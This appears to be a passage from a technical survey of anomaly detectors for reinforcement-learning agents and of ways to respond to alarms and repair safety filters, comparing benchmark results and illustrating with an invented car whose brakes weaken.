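Researchers have applied CUSUM to several kinds of score. Danesh and Fern use it on prediction errors. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* uses it on a score that combines conformal p-values from several inputs and is large when many of them are small. An input's conformal p-value is the share of normal examples that look at least as unusual as that input, so a series of small values suggests that something has changed.

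### A change in braking stays hidden until the car brakes

An alarm at the first braking step would still have come too late, because stopping from 6 m/s on the wet road takes 16.5 m and the car started braking with only 10 m left. The wrapper had to detect the change earlier, but cruising gives it almost no information about the brakes (see the first section).

This problem affects any detector that relies on observed transitions, because a transition shows only the effect of the action the agent took. Mittag and colleagues simulate such a case with a fault that weakens the change of state only after certain actions. A detector that ignores actions gets occasional odd readings, while one that accounts for them gets a consistent signal, but only when the agent takes one of the affected actions.

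Occasional braking may not trigger CUSUM. One step of full braking raises the sum to 2, and the slack brings it back to zero within four steps of cruising. If the car brakes for half a second once a minute, the sum never reaches 5. A designer could update the sum only on braking steps, so that the third one triggers the alarm however far apart they are.

Gentle braking may not reveal the problem. If the wet road limits the car to 1 m/s², a request for 0.5 m/s² works normally. Testing whether the car can still brake at 2 m/s² requires braking hard, preferably while the road ahead is clear. Such a test slows the journey, and nothing prompts the policy to perform it unless the designer builds it in.

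### Patterns over time without a transition model

Some faults produce only small errors at each step but leave a pattern over many steps. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of dust on a robot's camera, which causes a series of similar errors instead of random ones. They simulate this with noise in which each value depends on earlier ones, for example

Y_t = 0.95 · Y_{t−1} + ε_t,

where ε_t is a new random error. Because neighbouring values are similar, the fault may have little effect on any single transition. They argue that detectors based on one-step prediction errors are therefore likely to miss it.

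The DEXTER detector looks for patterns in the recent history of each state variable. It calculates 794 features of the last few values, such as the minimum, the number of peaks, and how strongly each value resembles earlier ones. An isolation forest then scores how unusual these features are. It repeatedly splits the training examples at random values of random features until each example is on its own. An unusual example needs fewer splits because few others are near it. DEXTER has one forest for each state variable and averages their scores. A version called DEXTER+C uses CUSUM to add up the evidence over time.

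Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, keep the isolation forests but replace the 794 features with two. One is the average of the values in the window. The other measures how similar the latest value x_w is to the earlier ones:

similarity = c · exp(−d / σ²), with d = Σ (x_w − x_i)²,

where c and σ are constants that the designer chooses, and the sum runs over the earlier values x_i in the window. The average is meant to reveal a lasting change in level, and the similarity a change in how the values vary within the window. Aljaafari and colleagues report that DEEDEE needs about 600 times less computing than DEXTER.

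In the car example, with c = 1 and σ² = 10, full braking on a dry road gives speeds of 6, 5, 4 and 3 m/s, so the average is 4.5 m/s and the similarity is 0.25. On the wet road, the speeds are 6, 5.5, 5 and 4.5 m/s, so the average is 5.25 m/s and the similarity is 0.70. If the car always brakes fully in training, the wet-road values stand out from the training values.

But if the car sometimes brakes at half force on a dry road, those stops produce exactly the same speeds as full braking on the wet road. DEEDEE doesn't receive the action, so it can't distinguish the two situations, and neither can DEXTER, despite its many more features. Both detectors also treat each state variable separately, so they may miss a fault that changes only the relationship between two variables, such as a speedometer that no longer matches the car's change in position.

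### Monitoring performance instead of transitions

All these detectors can raise an alarm about a change that doesn't affect the task. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that instead monitors how well the robot does its job. A new setting counts as a shift only if it raises the robot's expected cost. Each run has a cost between 0 and 1. For a robot arm, the cost could be 0 if it lifts an object and 1 if it fails. A new wall colour that doesn't affect the arm's success should not cause an alarm.

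This requires knowing how well the robot should perform under normal conditions. Its average cost in training is too optimistic, because training adapted the policy to those particular examples. Farid and colleagues use PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that limits how much worse a learned policy can do on new examples from the same source. The theory considers a probability distribution over policies before training, P₀, and another after training, P. The robot uses one policy drawn from P. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected cost is no more than

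C_train + √[ (D + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)) / (2m) ],

where C_train is the average cost in training, m is the number of training environments, and D measures how far P has moved from P₀. More environments make the bound tighter, while a larger D makes it looser.

Suppose a robot arm fails on 5% of 5,000 training objects, D is 5 and δ is 0.01. The second term is then about 0.05, so the arm should fail on no more than about 10% of new objects from the same source. In a new warehouse, it drops six of the first ten. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, says that if the true failure rate were at most 10%, the chance of so many failures would be at most

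exp(−2 · 10 · (0.6 − 0.1)²) = 0.7%.

The monitor can therefore raise an alarm with high confidence. If the arm had dropped only three of ten, the same calculation would give 45%, which is no real evidence of a shift.

Farid and colleagues developed two detectors on this principle. One calculates a p-value, as in the example, and the other compares confidence intervals for the cost in training and in use. Both can also indicate that the new environments are no worse than the training ones, and the p-value version can return "unknown" if the evidence is too weak for either conclusion. In tests with a grasping arm and a drone, the detectors found harmful changes within a handful of runs.

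If the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the drone has to crash several times before the monitor reacts. Farid and colleagues suggest a cost based on how close the drone comes to an obstacle, which a depth sensor can measure without a crash. The monitor still receives the cost only at the end of each run, so it can't raise an alarm during the first dangerous flight. It may also miss a moderate loss of performance, because the bound is higher than the true cost. For example, the arm's true failure rate could almost double, from 5% to 9%, and stay below the 10% bound.

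## How reliable are these detectors?

A detector's good scores are useless with a badly chosen alarm threshold, so researchers measure the scores and the alarms separately.

### Three measures

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates a detector's scores without setting a threshold. It is the probability that a random anomalous step scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

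Suppose the invented car's wrapper gives three dry-road steps scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three wet-road steps scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The wet-road step scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one wet-road step and one dry-road step, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

The false-alarm rate is the share of normal steps that score above the threshold. A threshold of 0.45 gives the car no false alarms but misses one of the three wet-road steps. A threshold of 0.25 catches all three but raises a false alarm on one in three dry-road steps. To compare detectors, researchers often set each detector's threshold to catch 95% of anomalous steps and then report the false-alarm rate.

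Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of a shift and the first alarm. If no alarm comes, researchers usually record the longest possible delay, so the average combines late alarms with missed shifts. The first alarm may also be a false one. A detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would have an average delay of about 20 steps, so a short delay is only good evidence of reliability if the false-alarm rate is also low.

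### Why a low rate still gives many alarms

At two decisions a second, or 7,200 an hour, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step would give the car about seven false alarms an hour. If its brakes develop a fault once in 1,000 hours, there would be about 7,200 false alarms for each real fault. The example criterion in the section on verification allowed at most one false alarm per 100 hours, or one in 720,000 steps.

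Thresholds in published tests are far less strict. In their ACTI study, Mittag and colleagues found that almost every detector raised alarms on about 5% of fault-free steps, or about 50 steps in a fault-free run of 1,000. Many of these alarms probably come in clusters, because a detector that averages over recent steps gives neighbouring steps similar scores.

A much stricter threshold would need more data. The study set its thresholds using 20 fault-free runs per policy, which total at most 20,000 steps. Confirming a false-alarm rate of one in 720,000 steps would take about 2.2 million steps with none.

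Nasvytis and colleagues aimed for false alarms in about 1% of normal runs. Their runs lasted about 200 steps, so this is roughly one false alarm every 20,000 steps. For the car, that would be one every three hours.

### DEXTER against PEDM

In their 2024 comparison, Nasvytis and colleagues used three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) and moving a robot arm to a target (Reacher). They trained each agent with random noise that had no pattern over time. At a random moment in each test run, the noise became correlated, so that each value depended on the value one or two steps earlier. The noise affected either the observations (a sensory shift) or the dynamics (a semantic shift). A simpler test used a signal containing only noise.

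They also tested faults from the original PEDM study, such as weakened or noisy actions, a changed body mass and an outside force, each in a minor and a severe version. The table gives the range of results in each group. The delays are for versions of both detectors that add up evidence with CUSUM. A delay of about 200 steps means the detector hardly ever raised an alarm.

| Disturbance | PEDM, AUROC | DEXTER, AUROC | PEDM, delay | DEXTER, delay |
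|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal of pure noise | 0.50–0.51 | 0.83–0.89 | 200 | 20–28 |
| Correlated sensor noise, cart-pole | 0.51–0.62 | 0.81–0.93 | 79–199 | 13–23 |
| Correlated sensor noise, Acrobot | 0.50–0.57 | 0.71–0.99 | 80–199 | 8–43 |
| Correlated sensor noise, Reacher | 0.50–0.87 | 0.60–0.97 | 18–201 | 12–197 |
| Correlated noise in the dynamics, cart-pole | 0.56–0.66 | 0.73–0.88 | 33–125 | 17–38 |
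| Correlated noise in the dynamics, Reacher | 0.50–0.55 | 0.51–0.70 | 189–201 | 61–199 |
| Minor faults, cart-pole | 0.59–0.82 | 0.72–0.76 | 76–200 | 42–48 |
| Minor faults, Reacher | 0.59–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 | 199–201 | 44–54 |
| Severe faults, cart-pole | 0.90–1.00 | 0.55–0.71 | 1–3 | 50–200 |
| Severe faults, Reacher | 0.56–0.99 | 0.62–0.73 | 53–201 | 52–130 |

DEXTER usually detected correlated noise better than PEDM, which was usually better at detecting severe faults. PEDM was often close to chance on correlated noise, as Nasvytis and colleagues had predicted for a detector that looks only one step ahead. DEXTER was also close to chance in some cases, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.56 when the noise in Reacher's dynamics depended on its previous value.

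A high AUROC did not guarantee that a detector would raise an alarm. On Reacher with a severe outside force, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98 but almost never raised an alarm before the run ended.

These AUROC values also somewhat overstate the detectors' reliability. If a detector gave normal steps the higher scores, Nasvytis and colleagues reversed the result, so a value of 0.3 became 0.7 and none could fall below 0.5. Anyone deploying a wrapper has to know beforehand whether high or low scores are suspicious.

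### Comparing the same moment in two runs

Nasvytis and colleagues compared scores from before and after the disturbance began in the same run. A detector can do well on this comparison by tracking how far the run has progressed.

Suppose the car always cruises first and brakes later, and the wrapper's score rises from 0.1 to 0.3 during braking because braking is harder to predict. If researchers label the braking steps as anomalous, the AUROC is a perfect 1, even if the road stays dry. Starting the disturbance at random times doesn't remove the problem, because the anomalous steps still come later in the run than the normal ones.

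Matched-time evaluation avoids this by comparing each score after the fault begins with the score at the same step of a fault-free run that started identically. If both roads are dry, both scores are 0.3 and the AUROC is correctly 0.5.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, measured this effect on a simulated lunar lander. They labelled the later part of fault-free runs as anomalous and calculated each detector's AUROC. A detector based on Lyapunov divergence, which measures how fast similar trajectories move apart, scored 0.81 although there was nothing to detect. In tests that did contain faults, its average AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 under matched-time evaluation, while PEDM's fell from 0.94 to 0.87.

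The same check in the ACTI study found that eight of 15 detectors, including PEDM and ACTI itself, appeared to detect faults in fault-free runs. In an early trial with one policy and no matching, knowing the agent's actions appeared to raise AUROC by 0.09, but the gain was 0.01 with matching and ten policies per task.

Matching has a limitation when a fault changes how the agent moves. By step 300, a faulty lander may be spinning while its fault-free twin has already landed. A high score then shows that the detector detected the spin, but not that it could have detected the fault before the spin began.

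### Nine faults on a simulated lander

OOD-RL-Bench compares eight detectors. Two of them, PEDM and CUSUM, appeared in the previous section. Three others are an autoencoder, Lyapunov divergence, and a measure of how much several prediction models disagree. Mahalanobis distance and kernel density measure how unusual each state is. The last, "time-series features", summarises a short window of recent values, much as DEXTER does.

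All eight detectors learned from 30 fault-free runs of one trained policy. Mittag and colleagues then tested them on 20 runs of up to 500 steps for each of nine faults. Each fault began at step 166, so a delay of 334 means the detector raised no alarm before the 500-step limit. For each fault, the table shows the detector with the highest matched-time AUROC and the one with the shortest delay.

| Fault | Highest AUROC | Its delay | Shortest delay (AUROC) |
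|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on every sensor | Time-series features, 0.999 | 0.1 | Same detector |
| Readings drop to zero | Time-series features, 0.998 | 0.9 | Same detector |
| Some readings in the wrong order | Time-series features, 0.999 | 0 | Same detector |
| All readings shift and vary more | Kernel density, 0.997 | 0 | Mahalanobis distance, 0 (0.981) |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM, 0.697 | 323 | Time-series features, 73 (0.533) |
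| Engine repeats an old command | Kernel density, 0.919 | 45 | Mahalanobis distance, 32 (0.889) |
| Every change of state is too large | PEDM, 0.927 | 297 | Time-series features, 27 (0.899) |
| Changes are too large only when the main engine fires | PEDM, 0.636 | 334 | CUSUM, 146 (0.470) |
| Changes grow larger over 200 steps | PEDM, 0.869 | 326 | Time-series features, 81 (0.799) |

Four of the five sensor faults were easy to detect. Late readings were the exception, because each one was a normal state from an earlier moment. Like the car's weakened brakes, the hardest fault affected only some steps, those on which the main engine fired. CUSUM had a shorter delay for this fault, but its AUROC of 0.47 suggests that its alarms had little to do with the fault.

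When the engine repeated old commands, the two detectors that examine single states did best. They don't use the actions, so they detected only that the lander had ended up in unusual states. By then it may be too late for a wrapper to intervene.

PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 0.87, but also the longest average delay, 272 steps. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data, and most faulty steps scored below it. Time-series features came second on AUROC with 0.84 and had the shortest average delay, 49 steps. The other detectors' average AUROCs ranged from 0.73 for kernel density to 0.50 for CUSUM, with Lyapunov divergence at 0.54.

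The size of the fault mattered as much as the choice of detector. PEDM's AUROC was 0.61 when every change of state was 15% too large, and 0.93 when every change was 120% too large. With its threshold set to catch 95% of the faulty steps, PEDM had a false-alarm rate of 70% for the smaller fault and 17% for the larger one.

The results for easily detected sensor faults may be less informative than they look. Mittag and colleagues altered the recorded observations after each run, so the agent had acted on correct readings. A real sensor fault would also change what the agent does. They tested one policy on one task, and they present the experiment as a demonstration of the framework, not a final ranking.

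### DEEDEE's claims

Aljaafari and colleagues tested DEEDEE, the detector with only two features per state variable, on the correlated noise from the DEXTER study. They ran 24 tests on the cart-pole and Reacher, 12 with sensor noise and 12 with noise in the dynamics. DEEDEE's AUROC averaged about 5 percentage points higher than DEXTER's for sensor noise and 9 points higher for noise in the dynamics. It beat DEXTER in 16 of the 24 tests and tied in one.

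They also state that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 tests of sensor noise, but their own results show PEDM ahead in one of them, with an AUROC of 0.87 to DEEDEE's 0.82. On Reacher, PEDM scored at least 0.95 in four of the five tests with severe faults, while DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72. On Pusher, a task in which a robot arm pushes an object, DEEDEE and DEXTER did about equally well and mostly better than PEDM.

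The claim that DEEDEE needs about 600 times less computing is based mainly on training time. DEEDEE trained in about two seconds, PEDM in four minutes and DEXTER in 20 minutes, which makes DEEDEE about 550 times faster to train than DEXTER but only about 110 times faster than PEDM. Aljaafari and colleagues don't report how long each detector takes per step in use, which matters more for a wrapper that has to keep up with a control loop.

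### ACTI and fourteen other detectors

Mittag and colleagues' ACTI study ran a broader test than OOD-RL-Bench's first one, with 15 detectors and six simulated tasks: the lunar lander, Acrobot, three walking or running robots, and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. For each task, the researchers trained ten policies and repeated the whole procedure with each one. They chose the size of each fault before running any detector to avoid accidentally favouring a particular detector.

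The main comparison used the four faults that the researchers could control in every task: sensor noise, missing readings, a sudden shift in all readings, and an actuator that ignores new commands. The table shows averages for some of the detectors. DEXTER+C is the version of DEXTER that uses CUSUM, and "simple prediction error" uses one neural network instead of PEDM's ensemble.

| Detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate when catching 95% of faulty steps | Delay in steps | Computing time per step |
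|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 13% | 11 | 1.7 µs |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22% | 13 | 222 µs |
| Simple prediction error | 0.911 | 24% | 12 | 0.6 µs |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 21% | 46 | 18,400 µs |
| DEXTER+C | 0.900 | 29% | 132 | 18,400 µs |
| Time-series features | 0.898 | 22% | 39 | 14 µs |
| CUSUM | 0.740 | 51% | 183 | 2.6 µs |

ACTI's advantage was largest for the weakest faults, where its AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for PEDM and 0.78 for DEXTER. For the strongest faults, PEDM's AUROC was almost as high as ACTI's. Mittag and colleagues recommend a version of ACTI without the reverse model. Its AUROC was not significantly different from the full version's, and it raised alarms about two steps earlier.

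Much of ACTI's advantage seems to come from averaging over time. At a medium fault size, scoring each step separately gave an AUROC of 0.93 and a delay of 2.2 steps. Averaging over 20 steps raised the AUROC to 0.97 but increased the delay to 6.2 steps. The simple prediction error performed nearly as well as PEDM and used a tiny fraction of the computing time, so PEDM's many guesses added little in these tests.

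Even ACTI's false-alarm rate of 13% would be too high for a wrapper that reacts to every alarm. The delays in the table come from thresholds with a false-alarm rate of about 4% to 5%, so some of the first alarms may be false.

The detectors did worse on two other kinds of fault. When readings arrived late, the best AUROC was 0.73 on the lander and 0.72 in Breakout. When a fault affected only one of Acrobot's actions, no detector exceeded 0.65. Both kinds of fault remain untested in four of the six tasks, where the researchers couldn't control the fault because its effect didn't grow steadily with its setting, or because the affected action was too rare or too common.

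### Do the rankings agree?

Developers have usually run the main comparison between their own detector and others, and their own has usually won. DEXTER came first in most of its developers' new tests, and DEEDEE and ACTI led on average in their developers' tests. According to Nasvytis and colleagues, PEDM also did best when its developers tested it on changed dynamics. DEEDEE and DEXTER share an author, and the DEEDEE study used the DEXTER team's implementations of the older detectors. The ACTI study did not include DEEDEE.

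OOD-RL-Bench's first test is a partial exception, because the researchers hadn't developed PEDM, the detector that came first. They later used the same framework to test their own detector, ACTI.

PEDM and DEXTER are the only two of these detectors that a second team has compared. PEDM was slightly ahead overall in the ACTI study, but that study didn't include correlated noise, on which DEXTER had done best. The two studies are therefore consistent, and they suggest that the ranking depends on the fault, which is a problem for an engineer who doesn't know which faults to expect.

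AUROC values also vary between studies by the same team. When every change of state was too large on the lander, PEDM scored 0.93 in OOD-RL-Bench's first test and 0.79 in the ACTI study. The later figure is probably the better guide because it averages ten policies and five fault sizes. PEDM's average delay fell from 272 steps to 13, probably partly because its threshold changed from the highest normal score to the 95th percentile, which gives earlier alarms but many more false ones. The tasks and faults also differed.

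### What the benchmarks leave out

The slowest faults in these tests develop over 200 to 400 steps. For the car, 400 steps take just over three minutes, while real brake pads wear down over years. Wear that slow has no clear starting point, so it is unclear what "detection delay" would mean. All the faults in the ACTI study's main comparison begin abruptly.

None of the tests combines several faults, which could hide one another. For example, if worn brakes slow the car half as much as expected and a faulty speedometer doubles every change in speed, the readings look normal during braking. A wrapper that checks only the speedometer would then miss both faults.

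Detectors also need more testing on tasks where the agent observes only part of the state, as Mittag and colleagues acknowledge for OOD-RL-Bench. Hidden conditions can make normal variation look like a fault. If a car often drives over wet patches that its sensors can't detect, a wrapper has to treat longer braking distances as normal, and may then miss worn brakes.

All the comparisons were done in simulation. Physical robots also have wear, loose connections and sensor errors that no one programmed. The tests didn't include a safety filter, so they don't show how often overrides cause false alarms or how well a detector works during the fallback policy's manoeuvres.

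Finally, the benchmarks count it as a success when a detector notices any change, even a harmless one. Nasvytis and colleagues counted a new pattern in the noise as an anomaly even at a noise level that had lowered a trained agent's reward by only about 1%. The ACTI researchers chose fault sizes by how much the data changed, not by how much worse the agent performed. If the invented car gets new tyres that grip slightly better, a detector that notices the change scores a success in such a test, although the car's operator would see it as another false alarm.

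## What should happen after an alarm, and can the filter be repaired?

A wrapper's alarm improves safety only if the system responds to it. The filter that normally protects the system may have stopped working by then, because a semantic shift can invalidate the filter too, as the wet road did in the first section.

Suppose the invented car's brakes lose half their force and slow it by only 1 m/s². At 6 m/s, its stopping distance under continuous braking doubles from 9 m to 18 m. A filter with the old parameters still waits until 9 m are left before it brakes fully, and the car hits the obstacle at √(6² − 2 · 1 · 9), or about 4.2 m/s. The filter's calculation is already wrong 15 m from the obstacle, where it shows 6 m to spare although the car needs 3 m more than it has to stop.

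An alarm during this emergency stop would again come too late, so the evidence has to come from earlier braking, such as a hard stop at a traffic light.

Some changes are harmless. If a mechanic fits brakes that are twice as strong, the old filter keeps the car farther from obstacles than necessary, but the car stays safe.

### Which responses still work?

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* that a system should keep checking its filter's modelling assumptions while it runs, and they ask what it should do when it finds a mismatch. It could stop, switch to the fallback policy, call a person, tighten the filter, update the filter's model or retrain the agent. Several of these responses rely on the dynamics that have just changed.

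For the car, stopping and switching to the fallback policy both mean full braking, which depends entirely on the brakes. Full braking still works on an empty road, where 18 m is no problem. For other machines, the two responses can differ. A drone that has lost some thrust may be unable to hover, as its fallback policy requires, but still be able to land. A learned fallback policy has the further weakness that it learned to recover under the old dynamics.

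A person doesn't need the filter's model and may have options the filter lacks, such as steering onto the verge. But the person has the same weak brakes and needs time to take over. If that takes three seconds, a car moving at 6 m/s covers 18 m before the person can brake. False alarms make this worse because, as Mittag and colleagues warn, they can train operators to disregard alerts.

Tightening the filter means keeping its model but demanding a larger margin. The designer doesn't need to know the new dynamics exactly, but the margin must be large enough to cover them. The car with half its braking force needs twice the stopping distance, so adding 50% would not protect it. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) describes a way to set the margin automatically for cruise-control agents. The filter records how far off its recent predictions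 were and converts a high percentile of those errors into a margin. Neither its prediction model nor the agent changes. This works only if the recent errors reflect the danger ahead, and the designer can learn little about the brakes from errors recorded while cruising.

Updating the model removes the false assumption, but it requires data on the new dynamics, such as data from hard braking in the car example. The update also doesn't help if the car is already too close to the obstacle to stop. If the car is 12 m away and moving at 6 m/s when the filter is updated with the true braking force, no action passes the corrected filter. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) adds that safety value functions are hard to adapt after deployment, whether they are constructed by engineers or approximated by neural networks.

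Retraining the agent can't restore the guarantee, because the guarantee never depended on the agent. Retraining can recover lost performance, but it takes many steps of experience, and the agent may unlearn safe behaviour. *SafeAdapt* (2026) addresses that risk by certifying a region of policy parameters that meet the safety constraints on the original task. The method moves each update back into that region and works with any learning algorithm. In two grid worlds, the updated agents stayed safe on the original task, while agents trained with ordinary methods for preventing forgetting lost their safe behaviour. The certificate covers only the original task and its data, so it doesn't show that the agent is safe under the new dynamics.

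After an alarm, the car should slow down while it still has room and stay slow until engineers have corrected the filter. Retraining the agent makes sense only after that, because the agent will learn from whatever the filter permits.

### Do alarms come in time to prevent accidents?

In *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024), some of PEDM's developers examined whether detection makes a system safer. They used a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a box and move it to a target. They counted it as an accident if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm. In its training environment, the arm succeeded in 99 of 100 runs and had no accidents.

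The researchers then changed the environment in five ways and ran the same agent 100 times under each change. For every accident, they replayed the run, holding the arm still from an earlier step each time, until the accident no longer happened. An alarm counted as timely only if it came before that step. The table gives the results for PEDM, with a threshold that 1% of normal steps exceeded.

| Change | Runs that completed the task | Runs with an accident | Accidents that standing still could prevent | Accidents with a timely alarm | Accident-free runs with an alarm |
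|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Box that moves by itself | 44 | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

PEDM and two simpler detectors did well on the usual measure, with average AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.90 for distinguishing changed environments from the normal one. But on average they raised a timely alarm for only 52% to 65% of accidents, and they also raised an alarm in 81% to 85% of accident-free runs. The gap was clearest with the moving box, where PEDM's AUROC was 0.98 but its alarm came in time for only 29% of the accidents.

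The heavy box resembles the car's weak brakes because its weight doesn't show until the arm tries to lift it, and by then there may be too little time to prevent an accident. To be in time, the alarm had to come 19 steps before the accident on average. PEDM still did much better than the other two detectors, which caught 10% and 13% of the accidents in time, because it takes the arm's actions into account. For a box near the edge of the table, a detector that compared each state with stored normal states did best, at 92%.

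PEDM raised timely alarms for about 122 of the 198 accidents, based on its percentages. If the arm had stood still after each alarm, accidents might have fallen by more than half. The arm would also have stopped in about 227 runs that would have ended without an accident, nearly two for every accident prevented. These are estimates, because Haider and colleagues didn't run the detector and the fallback together, and stopping before the latest safe moment might not always prevent an accident.

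The results also depend on the fallback. Standing still could have prevented 124 of the 130 accidents in the first four environments, but only 27 of the 68 in the environment with the moving box. Standing still works reliably only if the box stays where it is, and in this environment it no longer did. A better detector could not have prevented the other 41 accidents without a better fallback policy.

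### Repairing a filter when the change is known

An engineer who knows what has changed can correct the filter without waiting for an alarm. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) links the filter to a vehicle's other engineering models, so that a new value in one automatically reaches the filter. If someone records a heavier load, for example, the method recalculates the stopping distance.

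Safety consistency means that the filter's assumptions agree with the rest of the vehicle's models. It is mandatory, and engineers can restore it by direct calculation. Behavioural consistency means that the agent still performs well enough with the filter. A neural network has no parameter labelled "braking force" to compare with a data sheet, so engineers have to measure its behaviour, for instance its success rate, and set a minimum for each measure. If the agent falls below a minimum, they have to retrain it.

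The experiment used a simulated unicycle, a point that moves in a plane with a certain speed and heading. At each step the agent chose a forward or braking force and how fast to turn. It had to reach a goal among ten circular obstacles within 150 steps, and the obstacles, starting point and goal changed in every run. For each obstacle, the filter used a control barrier function:

h = distance to the obstacle − m · v² / (2F),

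where m is the mass, v is the speed towards the obstacle and F is the maximum braking force. The filter corrected unsafe actions by projection.

Stolz and colleagues trained five agents with PPO and the filter on, each with different training settings. The initial braking and accelerating forces were 2 and the mass was 1, the same values as for the invented car. They then varied both forces from 0.5 to 3.5 and the mass from 0.4 to 1.6. For each value, they ran every agent 100 times under four conditions:

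- The filter kept its old parameters.
- The filter received the new parameters.
- The filter received the new parameters, and the agent trained for another 200,000 steps.
- The filter received the new parameters, and the agent trained again from scratch for two million steps.

With the old parameters, collisions occurred mainly when the braking force was low or the mass was high, the two changes that lengthen the stopping distance. With the new parameters, no collisions occurred at any value. The safety proof predicts this result, since the filter had the exact values and the simulation had no noise.

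When the braking force was low, the corrected filter had to keep the unicycle farther from obstacles and intervened more often. It gave the agent more freedom when the braking force was high, and the agent then reached the goal more often. Further training helped mainly when the accelerating force was high, a case in which the corrected filter alone had slightly worsened the agent's performance. In the other cases, neither continuing the training nor starting it again made much difference. Stolz and colleagues attribute this partly to the simple task, and expect larger effects on more complex systems and on agents that operate closer to their limits.

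The experiment supports correcting the filter first, but it leaves out the hardest part of handling a real fault, which is detecting the change and estimating the new braking force from noisy measurements. The method therefore suits a planned change, such as a new motor, better than a sudden one, such as a wet road.

### Why the intervention rate is a poor warning sign

The intervention rate seems like a natural way to check whether the agent and the filter are still well matched. If the filter overrides the agent more often than before, the agent has presumably become less suited to the vehicle.

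In the unicycle experiment, more frequent interventions often did not mean worse performance. When the vehicle had a lower mass or a higher accelerating force, the filter intervened more often, but the agents earned similar or higher rewards and reached the goal about as often or more often. A likely reason is that a vehicle with less mass or more force accelerates faster, so it reaches the filter's limits and needs correction more often, but also gets to the goal sooner.

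As the chattering example showed, the rate also doesn't measure how much the overrides disturb the system. A falling rate can be just as misleading. With weak brakes, the invented car's outdated filter begins to override at 9 m instead of the required 18 m, so it intervenes less on the approach and the car crashes.

Checking whether the median reward per run fell below a minimum identified poor performance in most cases. But an agent can earn reward in ways the designer didn't intend, so Stolz and colleagues recommend combining reward with measures of success at the task, such as how often the agent reaches the goal.

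### Filters that learn while they run

When nobody knows the new values, the filter has to learn them without losing its safety proof. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes this possible by proving safety in advance for a family of models. The proof contains symbols for the unknown quantities, and the filter fills in bounds on them during use.

One of their examples is a train that must stop before a fixed point. If the controller requests acceleration u, the train actually accelerates at

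θ · u + φ,

where θ is how strongly the train responds and φ is a constant disturbance. Both are unknown, but the filter has a lower bound θ_min and an upper bound φ_max. If B is the strongest braking request, the train is certain to slow down by at least θ_min · B − φ_max, and its stopping distance is at most

v² / (2 · (θ_min · B − φ_max)).

The filter allows an acceleration only if the train could still stop in time after the next control step. As it measures the train's real acceleration, it tightens its bounds and can allow more. The original proof covers every valid set of bounds, so the filter doesn't need a new one. The guarantee is probabilistic because the measurements are noisy, and the designer must also prove that the rules for updating the bounds are correct.

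Suppose the invented car starts with θ_min = 0.5 and no disturbance. The strongest braking request is 2 m/s², but the filter can rely on only 1 m/s², so it requires 18 m to stop from 6 m/s. If measurements later establish that θ is at least 0.9, the required distance falls to 10 m.

In this design, new knowledge may only make the filter more permissive. This makes sense when θ is unknown but constant. But if the brakes later lose half their force, the filter still uses 0.9 and requires only 10 m. *LBA-CBF* (2026) describes the same weakness in many adaptive barrier-function filters, whose range of possible parameters shrinks as data accumulate and doesn't widen again after a change.

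Feng and colleagues come closer to a solution in another example, where a train runs on a track whose unknown slope can change by only a limited amount per metre. A slope measurement is accurate enough where the train takes it but becomes less informative as the train moves on, so the filter loosens the bound in proportion to the distance travelled. A designer could treat brake wear the same way. If brakes lose at most 1% of their force per week, the filter can lower θ_min at that rate until the next measurement. A sudden wet patch would still violate the assumption that braking force falls slowly.

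*LBA-CBF* is meant for such sudden changes. Its filter keeps several candidate models and scores each one by its prediction errors over the last W steps. W steps after a change, data from before it no longer affect the scores. With a window of eight half-second steps, this would take four seconds, during which the invented car would travel 24 m at 6 m/s. Candidates that differ only in braking force get the same scores until the car brakes.

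*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further by learning the transition probabilities themselves, and it updates the shield and the agent together as data come in. Some earlier adaptive shields needed a formula for the dynamics. Fulton and colleagues had also argued for rebuilding the model and then deriving new control rules with a proof. They found that small corrections to the old model seemed to work when errors were small and occasional, but they considered this approach unprincipled. In exploratory tests on the Atari game Road Runner, an agent that learned the effects of its own actions produced far better constraints than those based on the designers' assumptions.

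### Repairing the rules themselves

Sometimes the original safety rules become impossible to follow. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case for shields. GR(1) is a form of temporal logic that separates assumptions about the environment from guarantees the system must provide. It is restrictive enough for a computer to derive a shield from it in polynomial time, so the system can derive shields during use.

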